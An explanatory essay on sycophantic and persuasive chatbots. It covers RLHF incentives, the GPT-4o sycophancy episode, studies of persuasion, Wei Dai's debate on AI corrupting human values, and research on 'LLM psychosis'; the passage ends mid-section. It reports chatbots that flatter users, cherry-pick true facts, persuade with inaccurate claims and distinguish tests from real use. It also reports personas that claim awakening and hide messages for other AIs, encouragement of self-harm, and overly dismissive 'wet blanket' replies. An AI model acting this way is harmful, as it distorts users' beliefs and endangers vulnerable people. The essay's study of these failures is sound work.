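# Guarding one's own beliefs against persuasive and sycophantic AI

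## How can a chatbot distort what its user believes?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, many of them to check a hunch or get a second opinion. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, now advise their colleagues and other heavy users to protect their judgement in these conversations. They suggest, roughly, treating a chatbot's agreement as weak evidence and keeping some check on one's beliefs outside the chat. Their concerns range from everyday overconfidence to cases in which users lost touch with reality, and the researcher Wei Dai also worries about the effects on human values and philosophical reasoning.

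A chatbot can lead someone to a false belief through sycophancy or persuasion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, which amplifies beliefs they already hold. Persuasion moves users towards a conclusion that someone else chose, such as a political campaign, a company or, in the worst case, the AI system itself. The difference matters for self-defence because people can notice when something is pushing them towards a new conclusion, but sycophancy is harder to notice because it agrees with them.

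Sycophancy is also easy to confuse with error. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a hallucination, which has no basis in reality or in the available data, from a sycophantic reply, which is marked by its lean towards pleasing the user and may be perfectly accurate. Human flatterers do this on purpose, for their own gain, but a language model's agreement comes from its training data and the objectives its developers set. It also tends to appear only after the user has revealed an opinion, and in private, where no one else can question it.

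### How training on approval rewards agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text, train it further on examples of good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage as a loop in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In RLHF the scores are based on human ratings, usually through a second model that has learned to predict them.

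Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a chatbot more agreeable even if nobody deliberately rewards agreement. Human raters can't check everything, and two answers may look equally good to a rater except that one endorses the rater's own view. If raters choose that one even slightly more often, agreement gets slightly more reward on average, and over many prompts the updates make the model more agreeable. RLHF can also make errors harder to spot. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found, using models that are now old, that it made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators.

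The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone worked badly together. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

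The checks before release also failed. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its deployment process, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so the company launched it. Those user trials measured things like thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage. Nearly the same kind of approval had helped to make the model sycophantic, so a sycophantic model will pass such a test because of its sycophancy.

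### How true facts can mislead

A chatbot can mislead its user without a single false statement. Take a user who is at even odds on some belief, 1 to 1, and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot comes back with five supporting facts. All five are true, and the user judges each one twice as likely to turn up if the belief is true as if it is false. If the facts are a random sample of what is out there, and independent of each other, Bayes' rule tells the user to double the odds for each of them:

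1:1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32:1

That is about 97% confidence. Now suppose instead that the chatbot looks for support whether or not the belief is true, and that there is enough material for it to find five such facts either way. Finding them is then no evidence that the belief is true, so the odds should stay at 1 to 1.

Real cases will often fall somewhere in between. If the chatbot's search for five supporting facts always succeeds when the belief is true and succeeds four times in five when it is false, the five facts together multiply the odds by 1/0.8 = 1.25, which takes the user from 50% to about 56%. To know which calculation applies, the user has to know how the chatbot picked the facts, and they can't tell that from the facts alone.

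Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this problem with a formal model and then an experiment. In the model, a reasoner sees initial data *d*₀ and assigns each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The reasoner picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, according to those probabilities and shares it with the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot replies with data from the real process, and over many rounds the reasoner approaches the truth, or the nearest available hypothesis. A sycophantic chatbot replies with data drawn from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), as if *h*\* were true. The reasoner mistakes these data for independent evidence and updates as usual.

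Averaged over all the hypotheses a reasoner might have picked, the chat leaves the expected probability of *h* unchanged at *p*(*h* | *d*₀). (The new data arrive with probability Σ *p*(*d* | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀), which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel.) But each reasoner keeps receiving data that fit their own *h*\* and grows surer of it. If the initial data gave the truth a 10% chance, about one reasoner in ten ends up certain of the truth and the rest end up certain of something false. This doesn't require confirmation bias, only the mistaken assumption that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample. Other modelling work finds that confidence can spiral even in ideal Bayesians.

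To see whether people behave this way, Batista and Griffiths adapted a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They recruited 557 people online, showed them the numbers 2-4-6 and asked for the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, like "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them a new triple. The experiment varied how the chatbot chose it.

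| How the chatbot chose new triples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even-number triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and people who saw random triples found it five times as often. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to validate them enthusiastically but given no guidance on triples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. That is no worse than with the unmodified chatbot, which fits the idea that the choice of examples does more damage than the praise.

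The experiment has limits. Seven in ten people failed to discover the rule even with random triples, and the difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting triples was not statistically significant. The puzzle is abstract, with nothing at stake, and nobody knows yet whether political or personal beliefs would respond the same way. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the model may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify it, which would be instruction-following rather than sycophancy, though the effect on the user would be the same.

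### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Chatbots are probably becoming less sycophantic, at least on the tests that developers run. In one 2025 study that Batista and Griffiths review, a statement like "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average, and the worst family did so 95.1% of the time. More recently, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a developer's account of its tests on a new model) that sycophancy had "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones, had become slightly more common.

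That side effect matters because a chatbot that criticises every idea is as uninformative as one that praises every idea. In both cases, the reply doesn't depend on how good the idea is. Anthropic also found that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far, but a good test score is still somewhat weaker evidence of how the model behaves in private chats. A test that counts flattering or false replies would also miss what happened in the number puzzle, where the default chatbot's triples were valid examples of the rule.

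### When someone else picks the conclusion

The evidence on persuasion is much larger, and most of it concerns politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The average conversation shifted agreement by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training shifted it by an estimated 15.9 points, and by an estimated 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. One month after a chat with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

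Tailoring the argument to a participant's personal data added less than half a point on average. Prompting the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence made more difference, shifting people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 when the prompt only told it to be persuasive. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share was 78% under other prompts and only 62% under the fact-heavy one. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling a model to fabricate information made it no more convincing. Perhaps accuracy falls because a model that makes more and more claims runs out of accurate ones.

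*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the persuasive effects of seven models from 2025 with those of campaign advertisements in a study of 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison is a bit uneven, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical chat ran to seven turns. The researchers also measured opinions only immediately afterwards. The same fact-heavy prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20 points to 11.

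Later the same year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matching AI against elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for cash prizes. They shifted strangers' views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. Claude Opus 4.6 also raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers when each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' own firm had raised money for.

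The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and limited it to human message length, that number fell to about 12, and its lead over the debaters, who had by then had eight hours of coaching, disappeared. Participants could also hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is more troubling for anyone who hopes to defend themselves by reading carefully. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

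These effects mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A single fourteen-minute conversation therefore has little lasting effect. We don't yet know whether regular conversations sustain or compound the effect, which is the question that matters most for heavy users.

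### Mercier's objection

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people worry too much about these risks. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he argued that persuasion is limited mainly by attention, since there is already more writing on any topic than anyone will read. An AI might one day write a book more persuasive than any human author's, but "five people are going to read the book", and they will probably have strong views already. He also accepted the host's summary that the upper limit of persuasiveness is not far above the level of the most persuasive humans. If so, AI cannot achieve superpersuasion, the hypothetical ability to change people's minds far better than any human can.

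Mercier conceded that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive than his books are if he could talk to each of his readers individually. But Mercier couldn't see how to scale that up, because people don't have the time. *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) republished a passage in which he acknowledges that he doesn't know much about language models in particular.

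Chatbots have since supplied half of what Mercier thought was missing. They can hold a separate conversation with every reader at once, and in the 2025 experiments Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Mercier still has a good point about mass persuasion, because the user's time is scarce. The participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. But scarce attention doesn't protect a person who already spends an hour a day with a chatbot. Knowing that the arguments come from a machine doesn't seem to help much either, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive.

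He may be closer to right about the ceiling on persuasion. AI's lead over elite debaters is only about five points and disappears at human typing speed, which is far from mind control. That result is weaker evidence about future systems, which might find better methods than sheer volume. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes a middle position. It predicts that a powerful AI could talk most people into something slightly crazy, for instance that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them, but not into believing that 1 + 1 = 3. The adviser example doesn't require superhuman eloquence. An assistant that someone consults every day, and that chooses which evidence about the adviser they see, could do much of the persuading with the five-facts trick.

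## Why does Wei Dai think AI could corrupt human values and philosophy?

A user who suspects a chatbot of hand-picking its facts can look for other facts. Moral and philosophical claims are harder to check, because people don't agree on what would count as checking them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for cryptography and digital currencies, has been writing about this problem since 2018. He thinks AI could damage people's values and philosophical reasoning even when it is trying to help, and that anyone who wants to do such damage will have an advantage over the people trying to prevent it.

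### Adversarial examples for human values

Dai starts from a well-known weakness of machine learning systems, which tend to do well on inputs like those they learned from but can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can also search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a system give a badly wrong answer. For instance, changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Dai sees the human mind as partly a collection of similar learning systems, put together with little foresight, so he expects human values to have similar faults, which he calls human safety problems.

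Wei Dai used to think that people had something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning made him more pessimistic. He now suspects that people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and often behave badly outside it. If so, a helpful AI could do harm just by putting people in new situations.

AI might, for example, give people so much power so quickly that their moral ideas no longer apply and produce more or less random answers. It could invent pleasures that some part of the human motivational system can't resist, like a much stronger version of social media. It could also write an extremely persuasive but wrong moral argument at the user's request.

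Dai also worries about an AI that sincerely tries to find out what its user wants. Suppose it generates thousands of possible futures and recommends the one it predicts the user will rate highest. Some of those futures only look good to the user. The more futures the AI searches, the more likely it is to find one that the user badly overrates, and it may well recommend that one. The AI has then found an adversarial example for its user's values without anyone intending it.

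Dai accepts that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI. He worries that AI will speed up invention more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle the new technology.

In this analogy, a classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon is wrong about the animal, but it is less clear what a person's new values are wrong about when an argument has changed them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, suggests an answer that doesn't require moral facts. He describes the bad inputs as those that make people behave badly by the standard of their own "endorsed idealizations", roughly the judgements they would reach if they could think things through under good conditions. By that standard, someone who has joined a cult can be mistaken even if ethics has no objective truths. But the standard is vague, which causes problems later.

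### Would careful reasoning catch the error?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. He expected people's intuitive value judgements to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar environments. But people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has worked well in settings far from the one humans evolved in, whereas adversarial examples fool classifiers with images very close to the ones they trained on.

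Dai replied that explicit reasoning, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, may eventually reach the right answer but be wrong for long periods first, and perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it ever get there. He agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But wishful thinking can push both in the same direction, or someone can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai thinks this check often works against human manipulators but would probably fail against a much stronger search for weaknesses. Even humans sometimes get past it, and he gives Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible examples.

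He also asked whether anyone had tried a similar cross-check in machine learning. Shah answered that adversarial examples for one deep learning model tend to fool others too, so combining several models mostly doesn't help.

Shah came to agree, on balance, that some arguments are probably adversarial examples for explicit reasoning, though he still thought the case was less clear than for classifiers. Neither he nor Dai could say how common such arguments are or how hard they would be for an AI to find. Dai's historical examples don't settle this, because cults also use isolation and social pressure, so their successes are weak evidence about what a text conversation can do alone.

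### Why attack looks easier than defence

Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation. He expects a world with many AIs, some pursuing their own goals and others loyal to different owners. Each owner would have a strong incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in ways that suit the owner, even when this harms others more than it benefits the owner.

The attacker can measure success by whether the target has accepted the new values or started doing things that benefit the attacker, so an AI can learn which approaches work. The persuasion experiments already measure success in this way.

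A defender has no such score. Suppose a woman gives up eating meat after a month of emails from a friend. Her AI assistant can tell that the emails changed her mind, but a good argument would have changed it too. To train the assistant to block manipulation, its developers would need correctly labeled examples of manipulation and honest argument, but on moral questions people disagree about which is which. She could cut off all outside contact, even with friends, since they might be repeating what another AI told them. Dai thinks this would protect her but greatly hinder her moral development.

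He adds that simple values have an advantage in this contest. Someone who cares about a single cause can tell an AI exactly what to promote and protect. But someone who has many values and is unsure how to weigh them can't ask an AI to block every change of mind, because some changes would be improvements.

The attacker's task is a little harder than Dai suggests. Agreement at the end of a chat is easy to measure, but an attacker usually wants a lasting conversion, and most of the AI's effect in the experiments had disappeared within months. An AI trained to produce immediate agreement might become excellent at causing changes that don't last. The attacker can still measure lasting change, though more slowly, while the defender has no test at all.

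### Could an AI filter protect its user?

Christiano was more hopeful. He imagined a future in which automated systems read most of his messages before he does and tell him what effect each one is meant to have. Dai asked how these systems would deal with an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts some ideology and starts spreading it to his friends. The AI would try to avoid detection by making each message look like part of a normal conversation about right and wrong.

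Dai tried to design a suitable filter. Christiano's AI could model what Dai would say if nobody had manipulated him, and flag any message that doesn't fit. But people change their minds for good reasons, so the model would have to predict those changes too. If Dai honestly came to a surprising conclusion, his own AI might warn him that sharing it would make Christiano's AI more likely to block him. Moral progress would then depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people think. Mistakes in the filters might also become permanent, since nobody could tell whether a person proposing a better model was trying to help or to attack.

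Christiano instead wanted a filter to examine what a message would do to its reader, without having to guess whether the sender was malicious. In his view, recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker's AI writes a hundred messages and sends the one it expects to mislead him most, an equally capable AI on his side can make the same prediction about that message. If the message would lead him to a false conclusion, his AI can explain the mistake, and if it contains a threat, his AI can help him stick to his policy on threats.

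Dai answered that the attacker would rely on philosophical errors. Christiano and his AI might both be unable to detect these errors unless somebody has solved metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and which kinds reliably reach true conclusions.

Christiano responded with a simple model of a person, an AI and an attacker. It has three quantities:

- *X* is the person's true judgement, the one they would reach after ideal deliberation.
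- *X*′ is the judgement they actually express, after thinking and talking in the real world.
- *X*″ is the AI's best guess at *X* once it has seen *X*′, and the AI acts on this guess.

An attacker sends a message to distort *X*′ and hopes that *X*″ will follow. Call everything the attacker knows when choosing the message *K*, and suppose that the person's AI knows all of it too. Then, on average,

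E[*X*″ | *K*] = E[*X* | *K*]

The choice of message doesn't affect the right-hand side, because a message can change what the person says but not what they would have concluded under ideal conditions. So the attacker can't expect to push the AI's guess in any particular direction. For example, let *X* be how strongly someone should support a policy, from 0 to 100, and suppose both AIs predict that the message will add 20 points to the person's answer. If the person reads it and says 70, their AI treats that as 50. If their AI is unsure how large the push is, it gives the answer less weight.

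Christiano listed several things the model leaves out. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation, and a real assistant's deference to its user is more complicated than treating the user's opinion as evidence. Other people's opinions are also evidence, and the attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't.

He then turned to Dai's philosophical conversation. Suppose the attacker's AI drafts a few plausible human messages and always sends the one that best supports the attacker's conclusion. No single message looks suspicious, but the errors add up. Christiano's AI can track which way each message pushes him, and it should eventually detect that the errors keep favouring the same side.

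He acknowledged the weak point, which is that honest inquiry also keeps favouring one side when that side is right. Only the attacker has seen the unsent drafts. The five supporting facts have the same problem, since their worth depends on how the chatbot picked them. Christiano thought this problem would arise only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and he and his AI do not, or when he has some other reason to leave the question partly to those people.

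Dai seems to have the stronger argument when it comes to philosophy. An AI could predict that a message will change someone's mind without being able to judge whether it should. The subtraction in Christiano's model works against a known attacker, but if an honest friend sends the same argument, some of those 20 points may be real learning. An AI that always subtracted them would stop its user from learning from other people. To subtract the right number, it would have to tell whether the argument is sound. Christiano's filter might work well for factual claims and threats, which are easier to judge.

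Christiano preferred to put off the hard moral questions until after the period of rapid technological change. Until then, he wanted AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He was less sure that people would stop arguing on the internet during that time.

### Counterarguments and odds

Shah proposed a more modest defence. If a user receives a persuasive letter about a philosophical question, her AI could tell her that the letter looks one-sided and offer to show her the counterarguments. Or it could tell her that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read this one.

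Dai objected that people fall for bad counterarguments too. Almost any argument has persuasive replies, so the AI could attach the same warning to every letter. Reading the replies would also expose the user to more superhuman persuasion, this time from her own AI. Her friends might stop sending her arguments because they feared her AI would talk her into the opposite view.

Shah's warning would still help a user somewhat. If she knows that an equally convincing letter exists for the other side, she has a good reason not to change her mind because of this one. That protects her existing opinions but doesn't help her find better ones. The warning also depends on her AI knowing the counterarguments. Shah conceded that the user would be in trouble if the letter convinced the AI too, though he saw no particular reason to expect that.

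The two also disagreed about how much the problem matters. When Dai asked for figures, Shah gave what he called "very fake numbers" to compare work on AI persuasion with work on alignment, by which he meant getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. He guessed that alignment was 100 times as likely to be an existential problem, one that could permanently ruin humanity's future. He also guessed that a piece of alignment work done now was 10 times as likely to target the right problem but 10 times as hard to produce. Those last two factors cancel, so his guesses make alignment work about 100 times as valuable.

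Dai found the first guess extreme and put his own ratio between 1 and 5. Dai used 10% as an example of the existential risk from alignment failure. At that level, Shah's ratio implies a risk from persuasion of about 0.1%, and Dai's implies one between 2% and 10%.

Shah defended the low number by pointing out how much would have to go wrong. People would have to choose to use AI for persuasion on a large scale, defences would have to fail or people would have to neglect them, and the result would have to be an existential catastrophe. He also thought he could find 10 to 300 other risks that would seem about as plausible after a similar amount of discussion. Finally, he counted only catastrophes that solving the persuasion problem would have prevented, and he thought a society that let persuasion ruin it would probably coordinate so badly that something else would have ruined it anyway.

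That last step lowers his figure a lot and makes it a poor guide to how much harm persuasion would do. Shah was estimating where researchers' extra effort would prevent the most catastrophes. His 0.1% could be right even if AI persuasion distorted the beliefs of millions of people, as long as humanity recovered or would have met disaster some other way.

Dai also worries about people who don't want to recover. Many people gain status by showing loyalty to a cause, and he expects some of them to ask their AIs to make their beliefs permanent, and others to copy them so as not to look less loyal. Shah expected people to use AI in status games but mostly not to give up the ability to change their minds. Christiano seems to take the broader danger more seriously than Shah does. He guessed that humanity would lose about 20% of the future's potential value by failing to think well about what it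 wants, while Dai thought the loss could easily exceed 50%. Christiano rated the problem as comparable in importance to alignment, with perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the investment.

### Does defence require solving metaphilosophy?

Dai (2019) argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that philosophical difficulty makes AI safety harder. In the discussion of that argument, he named two technical approaches he found promising. One is to solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The other is to build an AI that relies partly on idealised versions of humans, which might be able to repair the real user's values after someone has corrupted them.

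Shah preferred to start with an AI that is corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and leaves people in control. Careful overseers could then use it to help solve the philosophical problems. Dai pointed out that such an AI would often have to ask its overseers questions, and that in a fast-changing world these questions might corrupt them. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it and the overseers had worked out a theory of which ones were dangerous.

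But working out that theory is itself philosophy. Dai argued that if people have made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't be much help with it either. Shah saw no argument for this. He thought humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve there than in technology, but he called his intuitions on this extremely fragile and probably wrong.

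By 2025 Dai was citing the problem in his case for a long pause in AI development. He wrote that defence against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades, judging by the pace of comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. Some of his critics would rather save a pause for later, when AI is good enough to help with the philosophy. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would make later ones easier to arrange.

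His "may" matters because a partial solution might be enough. Dai has said that if people could define manipulation and get enough others to follow good norms of discussion, they might not need to solve metaphilosophy in the technical sense. Courts already recognise fraud and undue influence without a general theory of good reasoning, but they mostly deal with fairly crude cases, and Dai's attacker would take care to look like a thoughtful friend.

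In June 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published an interview with Dai. It discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science. There are good reasons to expect some lag. AI systems now prove new theorems, which Astral Codex Ten's *Links For July 2026 (Part 2)* (2026) lists among the milestones people once expected to mark the arrival of general AI. Software can check a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs without asking anyone's opinion. No such checker exists for ethics. Human ratings are a poor substitute, because training on them (RLHF) can make wrong answers more convincing. Companies can also make more money by automating engineering than by automating philosophy.

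The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, agrees that the lack of verifiable answers is the biggest part of the challenge but sees reasons for hope. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, are more confident. They argue that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that philosophical progress will probably increase significantly.

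They and Dai could both be right, since philosophy could speed up and still fall further behind technology if technology speeds up more. Theorem-proving shows how fast AI can improve when software can check the answers, but it is only indirect evidence about philosophy. Direct evidence may be hard to get because, as was discussed in another Forethought podcast in 2026, people struggle to evaluate philosophy beyond their own level. They might not be able to tell an AI that was superhuman at philosophy from one that was only superhuman at sounding right.

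## What did the "LLM psychosis" discussion establish?

Some people already rely on chatbots to judge theories that they can't judge themselves. By the summer of 2025, newcomers were submitting such theories to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, and its moderators were rejecting them. That July, Justis Mills wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) to explain to the newcomers what had probably happened.

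In a typical case, the chatbot picks a name for itself, often "Nova", and says it is grateful for its new identity. It tells the user that he or she is among the first to really understand it and that their conversations have awakened it. Together they discover a new framework for AI alignment, often involving evolution or recursion, or solve a problem the user has puzzled over for years. The chatbot may then encourage the user to tell the world, sometimes suggesting LessWrong as the place to post.

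"LLM psychosis" became an informal label for the more serious cases, in which people lose touch with reality through long conversations with a chatbot. Mills quoted a Reddit user whose partner believed that ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe and that he was now a superior human. Another user, with no history of mental illness, described a psychotic episode that began about a week after they first used a chatbot. They realised only afterwards that they had been playing with the idea that it was conscious and asking it leading questions.

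### Why chatbots claim to wake up

Mills explains that language models predict text by picking up small clues about who wrote it. A model that has also learned to please people can infer that a user would enjoy a spiritual conversation with a newly conscious machine, and it plays along without being asked. It will also act as the excited assistant of someone who writes like a scientist close to a breakthrough. Mills guesses that the model is matching the user's mood without intending to deceive, but he calls this an open empirical question.

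None of this settles whether AI systems are conscious. Mills thinks a chatbot probably has as much consciousness, if any, when it helps with geometry homework as when it announces its awakening. The doubtful claim is that the user has a special role. Separating that claim from belief in AI sentience matters because some people in the discussion objected to calling the belief in sentience a delusion, given that some experts take the possibility seriously.

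John David Pressman, who writes about the psychology of language models, thought the reports mixed several things together. He agreed that sycophancy was a real problem but also saw signs of a moral panic. ChatGPT had about 122 million daily users by one estimate. If one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that makes 12,200 of those users a year, and some of them will have been talking to ChatGPT at the time. Pressman also passed on the suggestion that people in a mental health crisis now fixate on chatbots where they once fixated on religious texts.

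Pressman suggested several reasons the conversations are so gripping. People who have heard that a chatbot is "just statistics" are unprepared when it displays something like emotion, and its replies encourage their amazement. Many users also can't tell the product's real features from text the model made up, such as a fake web search with invented links. ChatGPT's memory can carry the same story into the next chat, so starting again no longer gives the user a fresh view, and nobody else is there to object. Pressman drew on news reports, forum threads and people he had talked to, so these were plausible but untested guesses.

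### Do the personas have aims of their own?

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, saw the awakened characters as more sinister. She described AI personas that get their users to post messages online. Other people paste these messages into other chatbots, where a similar persona then appears. Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. She calls a persona parasitic only if it spreads this way and harms the user.

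Lopez sees hints that the personas act with some purpose. She argues that if chatbots only fed each user whatever that user was most susceptible to, the resulting beliefs would vary much more. Instead, themes such as AI sentience, liberation and harmony keep recurring, as do attempts to hide messages in text for other AIs. A therapist who writes on LessWrong as DaystarEld replied that different models are psychologically similar, so they drift towards similar themes, and that the people who post about these experiences may be alike too. The therapist thought the hidden messages looked more like role-play than like something an agent would need to communicate.

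Lopez agreed that the models are similar and that hidden messages aren't much evidence of agency on their own, but she argued that we should expect more of them if the personas do have aims. That's reasonable, but personas can also spread without having aims. One commenter noted that about a paragraph of a persona's writing is enough to make another chatbot continue in the same character. Any such text that also persuades people to repost it will multiply like a chain letter. Hidden messages that advanced a recognisable plan would be much stronger evidence of agency, but the discussion produced no clear example.

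### From simulated users to real chat logs

In August 2025, Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* tested several leading models on simulated users who showed psychotic symptoms over many turns of conversation. It measured whether the models recommended professional help and whether they pushed back. The replies could differ sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro hailed "a Copernican-level shift in perspective for the field of AI safety", while Kimi K2 wrote, "What you need right now is not validation, but immediate clinical help." Newer models have since replaced both. Because the users were simulated, the test can show what models write, but not whether their replies would damage a real person's beliefs.

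In September 2025, LessWrong's reference page on the topic, *LLM-Induced Psychosis* (2025), noted that nobody had published anything showing the phenomenon to be definite and real. By April 2026, LessWrong was pointing readers to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) as probably the best academic account. The researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. The logs held 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o.

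The researchers listed 28 behaviours and had a Gemini model mark which appeared in each message. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of human readers 77.9% of the time. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs it claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories about subjects such as faster-than-light travel.

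The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. The category is broad, and includes summaries of what the user has just said, which appeared in 36.3% of messages and which any good listener might offer. A clearer sign of sycophancy is that 37.5% of messages gave grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

The chatbots were also unreliable in emergencies. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it encouraged the user in a third of cases and discouraged violence in a sixth. (One passage puts encouragement at 17%, probably by mixing up the two figures.)

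Moore and colleagues also found that when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average, after adjusting for how far through the conversation the message came. After a romantic message from the user, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. These correlations don't show whether intimacy keeps people in the chat or people who are already absorbed become intimate.

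This sample can't show how common these spirals are, because people entered it only after something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. They also had no ordinary conversations for comparison. If GPT-4o was equally sycophantic with users who came to no harm, sycophancy alone doesn't explain why these 19 got into trouble. The researchers also had no official diagnoses and didn't know how the users would have fared without a chatbot. DaystarEld thinks the logs are hard to reconcile with the idea that these people would have had problems anyway. The logs show chatbots joining in the delusions and elaborating on them, but a person already on the way to a breakdown might have left a similar log.

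### Would newer models do the same?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) replayed conversations from 18 users to newer models. At each user turn, the tested model received the real conversation so far and wrote a reply, which another model scored. The next turn returned to the original transcript, so a good reply could not change the course of the conversation.

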